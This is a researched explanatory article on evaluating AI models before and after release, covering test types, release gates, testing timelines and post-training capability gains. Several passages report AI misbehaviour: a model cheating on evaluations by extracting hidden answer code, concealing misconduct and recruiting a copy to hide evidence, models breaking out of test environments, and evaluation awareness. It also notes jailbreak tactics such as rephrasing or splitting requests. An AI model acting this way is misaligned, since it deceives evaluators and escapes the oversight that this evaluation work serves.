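# Continuous evaluation of AI models after release compared with one-time testing before it

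## Testing before release and evaluation after it

AI models can help people write software, do research and answer medical questions. Some of the same abilities can help people break into computer networks or make weapons. Developers therefore evaluate their models by running structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. A pre-deployment test is an evaluation done before the developer releases a model to outside users. Continuous evaluation continues as long as the model is in use, and combines new tests of the released model with the study of what happens when people use it.

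AI products change after release, often without a change of name. For example, a developer might test and release a coding model in March, give it a web browser in May, and replace it with a newer version under the same product name in July. A customer who reads the March test results in August would be reading about a system that the developer no longer sells.

### A model's life from training to retirement

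Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of small processing units with connections of different strengths between them. Those strengths are numbers called weights, and training adjusts them until the network gives useful outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into six often overlapping stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they train a model on those data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the base model, largely through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Along the way, they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and one product name can cover several checkpoints in succession.

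In the fourth stage, system integration, developers turn the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Many systems also include a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. The coding model might at first only answer questions in a text box, but the same weights can do far more inside a scaffold that opens files, runs a program, feeds the error message back to the model and lets it try again.

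The last two stages are deployment and the monitoring and updating that follow it. Deployment is usually gradual. A company may first deploy a model internally, for its own staff, then release it to selected customers and later to the general public. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, observe that companies often put their most advanced systems to internal use first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies make those decisions than about how they decide on public releases. With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls and users send requests over the internet. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Later the developer fine-tunes the model further, connects it to new tools and eventually retires it. The developer can end all use of a hosted model by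 switching it off, but it cannot recall copies of open weights.

Evaluation can take place at every one of these points.

| Point in the model's life | What happens to the coding model | What evaluators can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer saves checkpoints over the winter | Test checkpoints for dangerous abilities as they appear |
| Internal deployment | The company's engineers use the model on their own code | Test it before staff use it widely, and watch what it does on company systems |
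| Limited release | Selected customers get the model after the March test | Compare early use with the test results |
| General release | Anyone can subscribe | Monitor real use and repeat tests |
| Update | A browser arrives in May and a new checkpoint in July | Test the changed system before and after the change |
| Retirement | The developer switches the model off | Study past records; if the weights are open, go on testing |

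Developers' safety policies commonly address when to evaluate models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gives during training, before deployment and after deployment as examples of when these policies schedule evaluations.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Capability tests measure what a model can do when testers try hard to get the most out of it. For the coding model, testers might build a mock company network and count how many steps of a break-in the model completes. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute when it was called the AI Safety Institute, describes several methods. Software can grade a model's answers to large sets of questions. In "capture the flag" tasks, a model has to find a marker hidden in a target computer.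 Experts can probe a model by hand, and researchers can compare people who use AI with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The institute expected a light round of automated tests to take a few days and a deep assessment with full expert probing to take several weeks.

Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do. The coding model may well be able to delete a failing test so that a broken program appears to work. A propensity test measures how often it does so when a user has only asked it to fix the program.

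Safeguard tests measure how well a product blocks misuse. Testers act as attackers and look for ways past its refusals and filters. They may rephrase a request or break it into smaller steps, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that both methods still sometimes work.

A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another, so evaluators need to distinguish between them. The AI Security Institute wanted access to two versions of each model: the one the developer meant to deploy, and a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes a model refuse. If a model refuses to attack a mock network, that suggests its safeguards work but doesn't show whether it could have carried out the attack. A capability score also doesn't measure risk. Ziosi and colleagues warn that such scores describe what a model can do, and that there is little guidance on how to use them to estimate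 how likely or severe a harm would be.

The browser added in May affects all three. The model can now read about a software flaw that was missing from its training data. It has new opportunities to act in ways its user did not ask for. It also takes in text written by strangers, some of whom may plant instructions to mislead it, so safeguards that the developer built for users' requests must now handle web pages too.

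### The release gate and what comes after it

A release gate is a rule that allows a release only if the pre-deployment tests meet a stated condition. Suppose the coding model's developer considers it dangerous for a model to complete 8 of 20 simulated attacks, and sets the gate at 3. The gap between 3 and 8 is a safety margin for later gains in capability and errors in the test. In March the model completes 2 attacks and passes. Ziosi and colleagues find that, in practice, some companies stop a release when a model reaches a capability threshold, while others strengthen protections. Companies often leave out the safety margin, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for one.

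Re-evaluation means running tests again on a model that is already in use. In May the developer could repeat the 20 attacks with the browser switched on. If the model now completes 6 of them, the system no longer meets the condition it met in March, even though its weights have not changed. The July checkpoint is a new set of weights, so a test before its launch is a pre-deployment test. But a developer that regards the checkpoint as a routine update to an old product may skip that test, and the gate then applies only to models that the developer chooses to call new.

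Deployment monitoring means collecting and analysing evidence from real use, such as samples of conversations, error reports and signs of misuse. In June, it might show that customers have begun to let the coding model manage live servers, a use nobody had in mind in March. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that many of the most consequential behaviours of AI systems emerge only after deployment, as users adapt to them and find new purposes for them. One of its examples is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Monitoring can reveal problems that no one thought to test for, but it is limited to what users happen to try. A repeated test can check for a dangerous ability before anyone has misused it.

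### Five assumptions behind a single test

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares pre-deployment testing of AI with crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys and clinical trials of medical devices. METR argues that testing before sale suits such products because the main risk falls on the consumer. One test before release would be enough for an AI model if five assumptions held.

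1. *The tested system is the one people use.* Evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than users will later have, as Ziosi and colleagues point out. Time pressure can widen the gap. The AI Security Institute considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are ready earlier and resemble the final one, and said that how to define a sufficient resemblance was an open scientific question.

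2. *The system does not change.* The coding model breaks this assumption twice by July. A model can also become more capable while its developer leaves it alone, because outsiders may publish a better scaffold or a new way around its safeguards. Researchers sometimes express the size of such improvements as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the effect.

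3. *The test brings out the model's full ability.* Elicitation is the effort that testers make to bring out the most a model can do: they vary the prompts and settings, fine-tune the model and build scaffolds for it. A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability, or that the testers did not find the way to it. The AI Security Institute said that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach the ceiling open to a well-motivated actor.

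4. *The model behaves in tests as it does in use.* Test tasks are tidier than real work, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* speaks of an "evaluation gap" because test results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in practice. There is also evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says that models have started to cheat more in evaluations and to learn when one is under way.

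5. *No serious risk arises before release.* METR lists three ways in which this can fail: thieves may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model in secret, and the model may pursue goals that nobody intended while it is still in training or internal use. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in the middle of safety testing, as Axios reported.

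Evaluators can learn more by testing a system again after release if it has changed or if the first test missed some of what it can do. Later tests don't help with dangers that arise before release, so evaluation for those has to start earlier.

### How outside testing became customary

Outside testing before release became customary after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a session chair's statement, lists ten countries, the European Union and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI as participants. The plan they agreed on already covered testing both before and after deployment, according to the UK government's announcement. A written statement to the UK Parliament records the companies' commitments to work with Britain's new institute on pre-deployment tests. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic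 have had similar arrangements since 2024 with the body that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026 (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations and that the new agreements also provide for tests after deployment. All these US arrangements are voluntary. The White House settled on its own voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

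### What is in dispute

Hardly anyone wants to abolish either testing before release or evaluation after it. METR calls pre-deployment testing an inadequate framework for managing AI risk, but says in the same article that it is probably necessary and that companies should not stop it. The AI Security Institute, which built its early reputation on tests before release, thought that a more sophisticated approach would test at intervals throughout a system's life. Vadlamani and colleagues argue for auditing deployed systems but accept that earlier tests catch some kinds of failure. The disagreement is about which evidence should be used for which decisions, and where additional effort should go.

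METR would direct resources earlier, to tests before staff use a model widely, forecasts of what the next model will be able to do, and security and monitoring inside the company, because it considers this work much more neglected. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, goes further. Axios quotes him as saying that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". Vadlamani and colleagues want tools that continuously check a system against set limits while it is in use.

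The case for strict testing before release is stronger when the release is harder to undo, because the decision then has to rest more on evidence from before it. If a re-evaluation in May shows that the hosted coding model has become dangerous, the developer can remove its browser access the same day. If the developer had published the weights in March, the same finding would come too late to prevent misuse of the copies.

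Evidence from real use can also be hard to interpret. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in American criminal justice to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in how often the tool wrongly marked people as likely to reoffend, and concluded that it discriminated against Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another standard, since a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. The two sides had chosen different definitions of fairness, so more data would not have settled the dispute. Anyone who monitors an AI model without first deciding what counts as a failure can run into the same difficulty, and will then have to resolve it while people are using the product.

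## What a test before release can and cannot show

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, a model for coding and other long professional tasks, on 22 September 2026. METR (2026) tested the model before its release to find out whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had access to the model over 10 business days and gave it five tasks. The test followed much the same steps as other pre-release tests, from choosing a threat to publishing a report. At each step, testers make choices that limit what the result can show.

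### From a threat to a score

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how large AI developers design their tests. A company first picks a broad area of threat, such as biological weapons. It then works out with experts how an attack might unfold and designs tests around that scenario. For the coding model, the scenario might be a beginner who wants to break into a company's network.

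The forum describes three common approaches. Testers can compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough to release. They can identify a bottleneck, a skill that the attack requires and attackers lack, and test whether the model supplies it. They can also simulate a large part of the attack and measure how much better beginners do with the model than without it. The comparison with an older model is usually enough for models well behind the leading ones. But if the developer misjudged the older model, the same mistake carries over to the new one.

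A test covers only the threat its designers had in mind. The AI Security Institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of cyber security to another, so a low score in one area does not show that the model would score low in the others. METR asked whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not assess the model's alignment (how far its behaviour matches what its developers intend) or check whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety thresholds. Someone who hears only that METR tested the model before release could easily assume that the test covered these too.

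METR had access to Opus 5.5 through an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. METR (2026) gives more detail about its access for the June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, so METR could test the version that customers would get. It also provided a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR could read the model's raw chain of thought, the text that a model writes while it works towards an answer, and OpenAI answered a questionnaire about risk.

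In the next step, elicitation, testers can miss an ability or overestimate one. If they tune their prompts and scaffold on the same tasks that they later score, the model will do better on those tasks than on new ones. The AI Security Institute therefore keeps the two sets apart. For the coding model, testers could tune the scaffold on a dozen practice attacks and hold back the 20 they will score. The institute also adapts its effort to the threat, doing more specialised work if the concern is a skilled and well-funded attacker, while for a beginner it wants prompts like those a beginner would write.

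In each run, the model works through a task, and software or experts score the result. One of the five tasks for Opus 5.5 was a low-budget version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Scores on such tasks are easy to interpret only if the model solves them in the intended way. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

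The cheating made the result almost impossible to interpret. METR tried to estimate the length of task the model could complete in half of its attempts, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It got about 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating, and did not consider any of these figures robust. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also "getting harder to measure".

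### From a score to a decision

The testers then compare the score with a threshold. The AI Security Institute wants to tie each threshold to a set of evaluations and define in advance which results would cross it. Otherwise, a developer eager to launch can decide afterwards that a high score was not so alarming.

METR had to make this comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol without a reliable measurement of its own. Based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it judged that the model did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. That judgment may well have been right, but it rested partly on the developer's figures, and the trend would be a poor guide if the model departed from it.

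A safety margin allows for errors of this kind, and simple statistics show how large it has to be. The coding model succeeded in 2 of 20 simulated attacks, or 10 per cent. If those 20 are a random sample of the attacks that matter, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 to 32 per cent. The upper end corresponds to more than 6 successes in 20, and the developer considers 8 dangerous. Chance alone could therefore account for over two-thirds of the distance between the score and the danger level, leaving little of the margin to cover improvements from a new browser or a better scaffold. With 200 attacks and the same success rate, the upper end would fall to about 15 per cent, but someone would have to build those 200 attacks.

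Testers can also apply a margin to future models. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, it concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or through models that copy themselves and escape control. When OpenAI produced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, METR checked whether it was such an increment and found no risky change in how OpenAI had built or trained it. METR also estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 2 hours and 42 minutes, which was in line with the trend. A forecast like this saves effort as long as someone checks each new model against it.

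The developer decides whether to release a model, and the decision is seldom a plain yes or no. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on Opus 5.5, treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons but not new ones. Anthropic released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models. It also temporarily tightened its protections against cyber misuse, which meant blocking some harmless requests. On AI research, the company judged that the model was far from able to replace its scientists and engineers. Its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI, and it described external test results as consistent with that.

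The developer also has a say in the last step, the published report. METR drafted the summary of its work on Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says that OpenAI's review did not alter its conclusions or tone, but it warns readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

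### How long testers get

The 10 business days that METR had with Opus 5.5 are fairly typical. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*). Some get less. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for GPT-6 Astra, cut the scope of its assessment to fit, and then received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

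The AI Security Institute plans its tests in tiers and moves up a tier when the results are worrying or surprising. It estimates that a light round takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A standard round, with some manual work and expert probing, takes an estimated one to two weeks more. Ten business days are therefore enough for the first tier, but if it turns up something alarming on the eighth day, the testers won't have time to find out what it means. By comparison, METR spent 11 weeks on a review of Anthropic as a company that same autumn, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

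When a short testing period leads to a wrong result, that result is usually a pass. Testers who run out of time try fewer prompts and build weaker scaffolds, which tends to lower the model's score, and a lower score makes a pass more likely.

### What a pass means

A high score on a test of dangerous abilities is stronger evidence than a low one. If the coding model breaks into a mock network without cheating, it has the ability to do so, at least under those conditions. If it fails, the testers may just not have found a way to bring out an ability it has. Passing a safety test therefore means only that a particular group of people, with the tools and time they had, did not get one version of the model to do something dangerous. The AI Security Institute considers the science too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe.

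Conclusions about behaviour are weaker still. A few thousand test runs can easily miss a failure that occurs once in a hundred thousand conversations. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results are a good guide to behaviour in settings that were not tested. But he thinks tests have produced strong evidence that today's systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

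METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that a clean test result can mean either that training has improved a model's behaviour or that it has taught the model to hide misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, which METR found reassuring in one respect, because if OpenAI could detect such open misconduct, it would probably also detect worse tendencies. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. It had already seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and OpenAI had reported attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR says that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot rule out hidden misbehaviour, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

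The same doubt applies to good test results for newer models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behaviour audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. But Anthropic says its alignment testing still has limits and, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), acknowledges that current evaluations cannot identify every potential failure before deployment.

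### The case for the gate

Tests before release are still useful. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues made one of the best-known arguments for requiring them. They saw three problems with the most capable models: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and capabilities can spread quickly to other people. Their proposed safety standards included assessing risks before deployment, having outside experts scrutinize the model, and using the results to decide whether and how to release it. They also called for monitoring after release.

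The main advantage of testing a model before release is that it can catch problems before they harm anyone outside the developer. A developer can withdraw a hosted model after release, but only once someone has noticed the problem, and by then users may have done damage that nobody can undo. It is also easier to fix what a test reveals and test again before customers depend on the model. Once they do, every fix risks breaking something they have built, and withdrawing the model costs the developer revenue.

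The argument for testing before release is much stronger for models with open weights. METR occasionally tests models after release without their developers' involvement, and in 2025 it published three such evaluations of open-weight models from the Chinese families DeepSeek and Qwen. If METR had found a dangerous ability in one of them, it could have warned governments and the public, but only a test before release could have prevented the model's spread.

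Advocates of testing before release also argue that it gives evaluators leverage. A developer that wants to launch on a certain date has a reason to answer evaluators' questions and fix what they find, and it loses much of that reason once the model is on sale. This holds only if someone other than the developer can delay the launch. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra, which supports his view. Evaluators also have reasons to stay on good terms with developers. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it such an incentive. Under voluntary agreements, a launch date mostly puts pressure on the evaluators. Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and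 specify how extensive they must be. Such laws would give evaluators leverage over developers that want to launch.

### Dangers that arise before release

In its January 2025 article, METR argues that release is too late for the main test, because thieves, employees and the model itself can all do harm before then. METR reasons that a developer can stop misuse by customers by taking a model off the market, and can stop the risks from internal use by ending that use. But once the developer has trained the model, someone can steal the weights even if nobody ever uses the model again. For a hosted model, a test just before release therefore comes after the irreversible step, training, and guards only a step that the developer could take back.

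METR compares powerful AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society demands strict security long before anyone uses them. It wants developers not to build models that their protections cannot handle. It also objects to companies developing models in secret until launch, because the public then bears the risk of theft or internal misuse without knowing about it. METR therefore asks companies to publish how they decide to train larger models and how they limit the risks of internal use, and to protect whistleblowers.

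METR itself grants that tests before release can prevent many harms, such as cybercrime by customers and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons, and calls them likely necessary. A developer can also run the same tests before its staff begin to use a model widely, which addresses much of the concern about internal use. Theft is a harder problem, because a test can help a developer judge how well it needs to guard the weights but cannot keep thieves out. When a developer plans to publish the weights, release is as irreversible as training, so METR's reasoning supports requiring a model to pass strict tests first.

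The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during safety testing, showed that tests can be dangerous. Capability tests are inherently risky because testers often remove a model's refusals, give it powerful tools and encourage it to try as hard as it can. Anthropic now measures how often its models try to cross the boundaries of a test environment. According to Help Net Security, Opus 5.5 did so about 85 per cent less often than two earlier models, and Anthropic said that every attempt was of low severity and that the model reported each one. Testers still cannot rely on a model's good behaviour to contain it, because its behaviour is what they are testing. Before the first run, they need an environment that they have checked for ways out, people who watch the runs and can stop them, and a plan for warning outsiders if something escapes.

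### The model and its surroundings

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that a model on its own is the wrong thing to test. One of their examples is a phishing email, which tricks people into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. The text of such an email may be an ordinary request to read a document. The link or attachment and the sender's intention make it harmful, and a model that only writes the text has no information about either. Training the model to refuse to write all such emails would also block a lot of normal office work. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, which for phishing means tools such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites.

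Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks with tools, without the additional safeguards that customers encounter. The model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. In the actual product, however, Anthropic sends most cyber security tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. The refusal rate therefore describes one component and is little guide to what an attacker would get from the product.

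There are also good replies to this objection. People need to know what a model can do before they can decide which outside defences to strengthen, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want experts to probe models for early warning. If a test shows that the coding model can find new flaws in widely used software, the companies that maintain that software need to know, whatever safeguards surround the model. The objection also does not apply to models with open weights. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its filters and connect it to whatever they like, so the developer cannot control its surroundings, and a test before publication can usefully measure only the model's own abilities.

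The obvious way to test a hosted product is to test the whole system, but this is difficult. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that each step from a model to a system, and from one system to several that interact, adds sources of variation to the result. "It's a mess," she said. Testers also need to know what the system will include. A complete test of the coding product in March would have had to include a browser that its developer did not add until May.

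## How a released model gains capability

The browser that raised the coding model's score from 2 to 6 of the 20 simulated attacks is a post-training enhancement, a technique that improves a trained model's performance without repeating its main training run. Developers, customers and outside researchers keep finding new ones, so a model's abilities can continue to grow after its release.

### The routes

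A language model on its own can only produce text. With tools, it can also look up facts, run programs or operate machines. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews a broad set of the enhancements known at the time. One of them was Toolformer, a small model that researchers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and several other tools. It beat GPT-3, a model about 26 times its size, on tests of factual knowledge and arithmetic, but having a translation tool did not make it much better at translation. In another project, researchers connected copies of GPT-4 to laboratory hardware, and the resulting system could plan and carry out chemical syntheses, which GPT-4 could not have carried out without the hardware.

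Users can also write better prompts, for example by adding solved problems or asking the model to reason step by step, though this seems to matter less than it once did. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compares prompts on successive OpenAI models. On a sample of 100 problems, elaborate instructions raised GPT-4o's score from 88 to 97 per cent, while GPT-5 scored 97 per cent with or without them. GPT-5 had almost no room left to improve on this test, so elaborate prompts may still help it with harder problems.

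A scaffold can organise a model's work in ways that a single prompt cannot. LATS, a scaffold from 2023, has a model explore several courses of action, test the code it writes and reflect on its failures. GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed GPT-4 with a basic prompt on a programming benchmark, though Davidson and colleagues estimate that this took about 80 times as much computation per problem.

Users can also get better results from a released model by having it attempt a task many times and keeping the best attempt. In one experiment, a small model wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second model, trained to spot correct solutions, chose among them. Together they outperformed a model almost 30 times larger. This method requires a person or program that can recognise the right answer. That is often easy in a cyber attack, where an attacker can check a stolen password by trying to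 log in.

Users can also let the model work longer on a single attempt. A token budget limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model can read and write before it has to stop. The computing a model uses while it works, rather than during training, is called inference compute.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that this can either make a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally, or enable it to do something it could not do before. Testers who make enough attempts before release may well discover an ability that appears occasionally, but they cannot discover one that fine-tuning has yet to create.

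Finally, a developer can replace the weights but keep the product's name. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and updated it that June. More recently, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and only the newer one completed both of the institute's simulated networks.

Whether the weights are open largely determines who can use each route.

| Route | Hosted model | Open weights |
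|---|---|---|
| Tools | The developer builds them in, and customers can connect their own through an API | Anyone |
| Prompts | Any user, subject to the developer's filters | Anyone, without filters |
| Scaffolds | Any customer with API access | Anyone |
| Many attempts or a larger token budget | Any customer who pays, up to the developer's usage limits | Anyone with enough computing |
| Fine-tuning | The developer, and customers if it offers the service | Anyone with suitable hardware and data |
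| New checkpoint under the old name | Only the developer, which can switch all users at once | Anyone can publish a modified version, but earlier copies remain in use |

The developer of a hosted model can watch for risky enhancements and limit or block them, but it cannot do this for a model with open weights. Thieves who steal a hosted model's weights can enhance it as freely as users of an open model can, so testers who work only through the hosted service may underestimate what thieves could do.

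### Compute-equivalent gain

These techniques improve results on different tests, and five points on a maths exam may represent more or less progress than five points on a quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore expressed each improvement as a multiple of training compute, which they called the compute-equivalent gain.

Suppose that a developer has trained similar models of several sizes, and that their score S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the training compute C:

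S = a + b·log10(C)

Here a is a constant, and b is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds. An enhancement now raises the score by ΔS while C stays the same. To reach the higher score without the enhancement, the developer would need a larger amount of compute, C′:

S + ΔS = a + b·log10(C′)

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives ΔS = b·log10(C′/C), and therefore

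C′/C = 10^(ΔS/b)

If b is 20 points and a new scaffold adds 14 points, the factor is 10^0.7, or about 5. The scaffold then raises the score on this test by about as much as using five times the training compute would.

The factor depends on b as much as on the scaffold. If ten times the compute added only 10 points, the same 14-point improvement would count as a factor of 25. As b approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. A large compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean that an enhancement is powerful, or just that extra training does little for that test.

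### The estimates of 2023

Davidson and colleagues relied on results from existing papers, which seldom had enough data to fit such a line. They mostly looked for cases in which a smaller model with an enhancement outscored a larger one without it. For example, GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train as Toolformer, so on the tests where Toolformer scored higher, its tools helped as much as increasing training compute more than 20-fold. In other cases, they estimated the equivalent increase from how quickly scores rose with training compute. One improved method of checking maths solutions added 8 points, while a model with 200 times the training compute scored 20 points higher. The method was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of about 200^(8/20), or 8.

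They sorted the enhancements into five types. The table gives one of their examples for each.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Computing per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts and maths | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
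| Choice of solution | Choosing among 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better training data | Learning from a larger model's explanations | About 10 | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. The computing used to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, and 0.01 per cent of that is $5,000. A great many organisations that could not afford to train GPT-4 could therefore afford to improve a model like it.

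The individual figures are rough, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. They took each enhancement from a single paper, whose writers had an interest in choosing favourable tests, and they usually kept the highest gain that a benchmark supported. Many of the larger models had received too little training for their size, which made extra compute look less useful and the enhancements look more useful. Re-estimating the gain from step-by-step reasoning with a different family of models gave factors of only 1.2 to 2 on seven tests and a meaningless result on an eighth. A fitted line gave one combination of techniques a factor of 1.2 million on a maths benchmark, and they considered some of these estimates implausibly high. The measure also fails when a model without the enhancement cannot do the task at all, as with the laboratory hardware.

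These estimates are now mainly of historical interest because they describe models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Today's reasoning models work step by step without a special prompt, so a factor of 5 or 20 is not a reliable estimate for a model released in 2026. In work for SaferAI, an AI risk assessment organisation, two researchers who sign as Eli and Joel tried to extend the estimates into a trend over time, but concluded that the data were insufficient and that experiments would be needed.

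*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates how high a score models can reach after post-training, given their pre-training compute. This upper level rises consistently with compute, but the scores of base models often do not. Their uneven scores are another problem for compute-equivalent gain, which needs a baseline that rises steadily.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

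In March 2024, METR published an experiment that measured such gains directly. METR tested agents on 195 tasks that it had kept out of its development work, such as repairing a faulty server, copying a simple online game and answering difficult questions with a browser. It allowed each agent 500,000 tokens per task, by which point performance had levelled off.

METR started with the raw GPT-4 base model in a basic scaffold that could only run commands and programs. It then replaced the base model with OpenAI's first public version, and later with the June 2023 update. After that, METR kept the model fixed and improved the scaffold, adding tools for browsing, file editing and vision. In the last version, the model proposed eight possible actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them.

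OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate from 5 per cent (plus or minus 2) to 30 per cent (plus or minus 6). Switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold produced a similar gain. METR's own improvements raised the rate to 38 per cent (plus or minus 6), but this further gain was not statistically significant. If the 30 and 38 per cent results are treated as independent, the true gain could be anywhere from zero to about 16 percentage points. METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

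The larger gain overstates the improvement after release because it includes the effect of work OpenAI did before releasing GPT-4. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, which may have made OpenAI's contribution look bigger. The smaller gain may be an underestimate, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service and thought that full access to the weights might give substantially stronger results. Most of METR's tasks were also harmless, and a developer is likely to have trained its model more on harmless tasks than on dangerous ones, which would leave others more room to improve it on the dangerous ones.

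METR also tried two open-source scaffolds, and both did noticeably worse than its basic one. Later evidence on scaffolds is mixed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the best scaffolds built by outsiders with a minimal one on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering. In late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent over the minimal one, but the gap had begun to close by the time of the report, which covers models up to October 2025. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important, the test had become too easy, or outsiders needed more time to build scaffolds for the newest models.

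### Larger budgets

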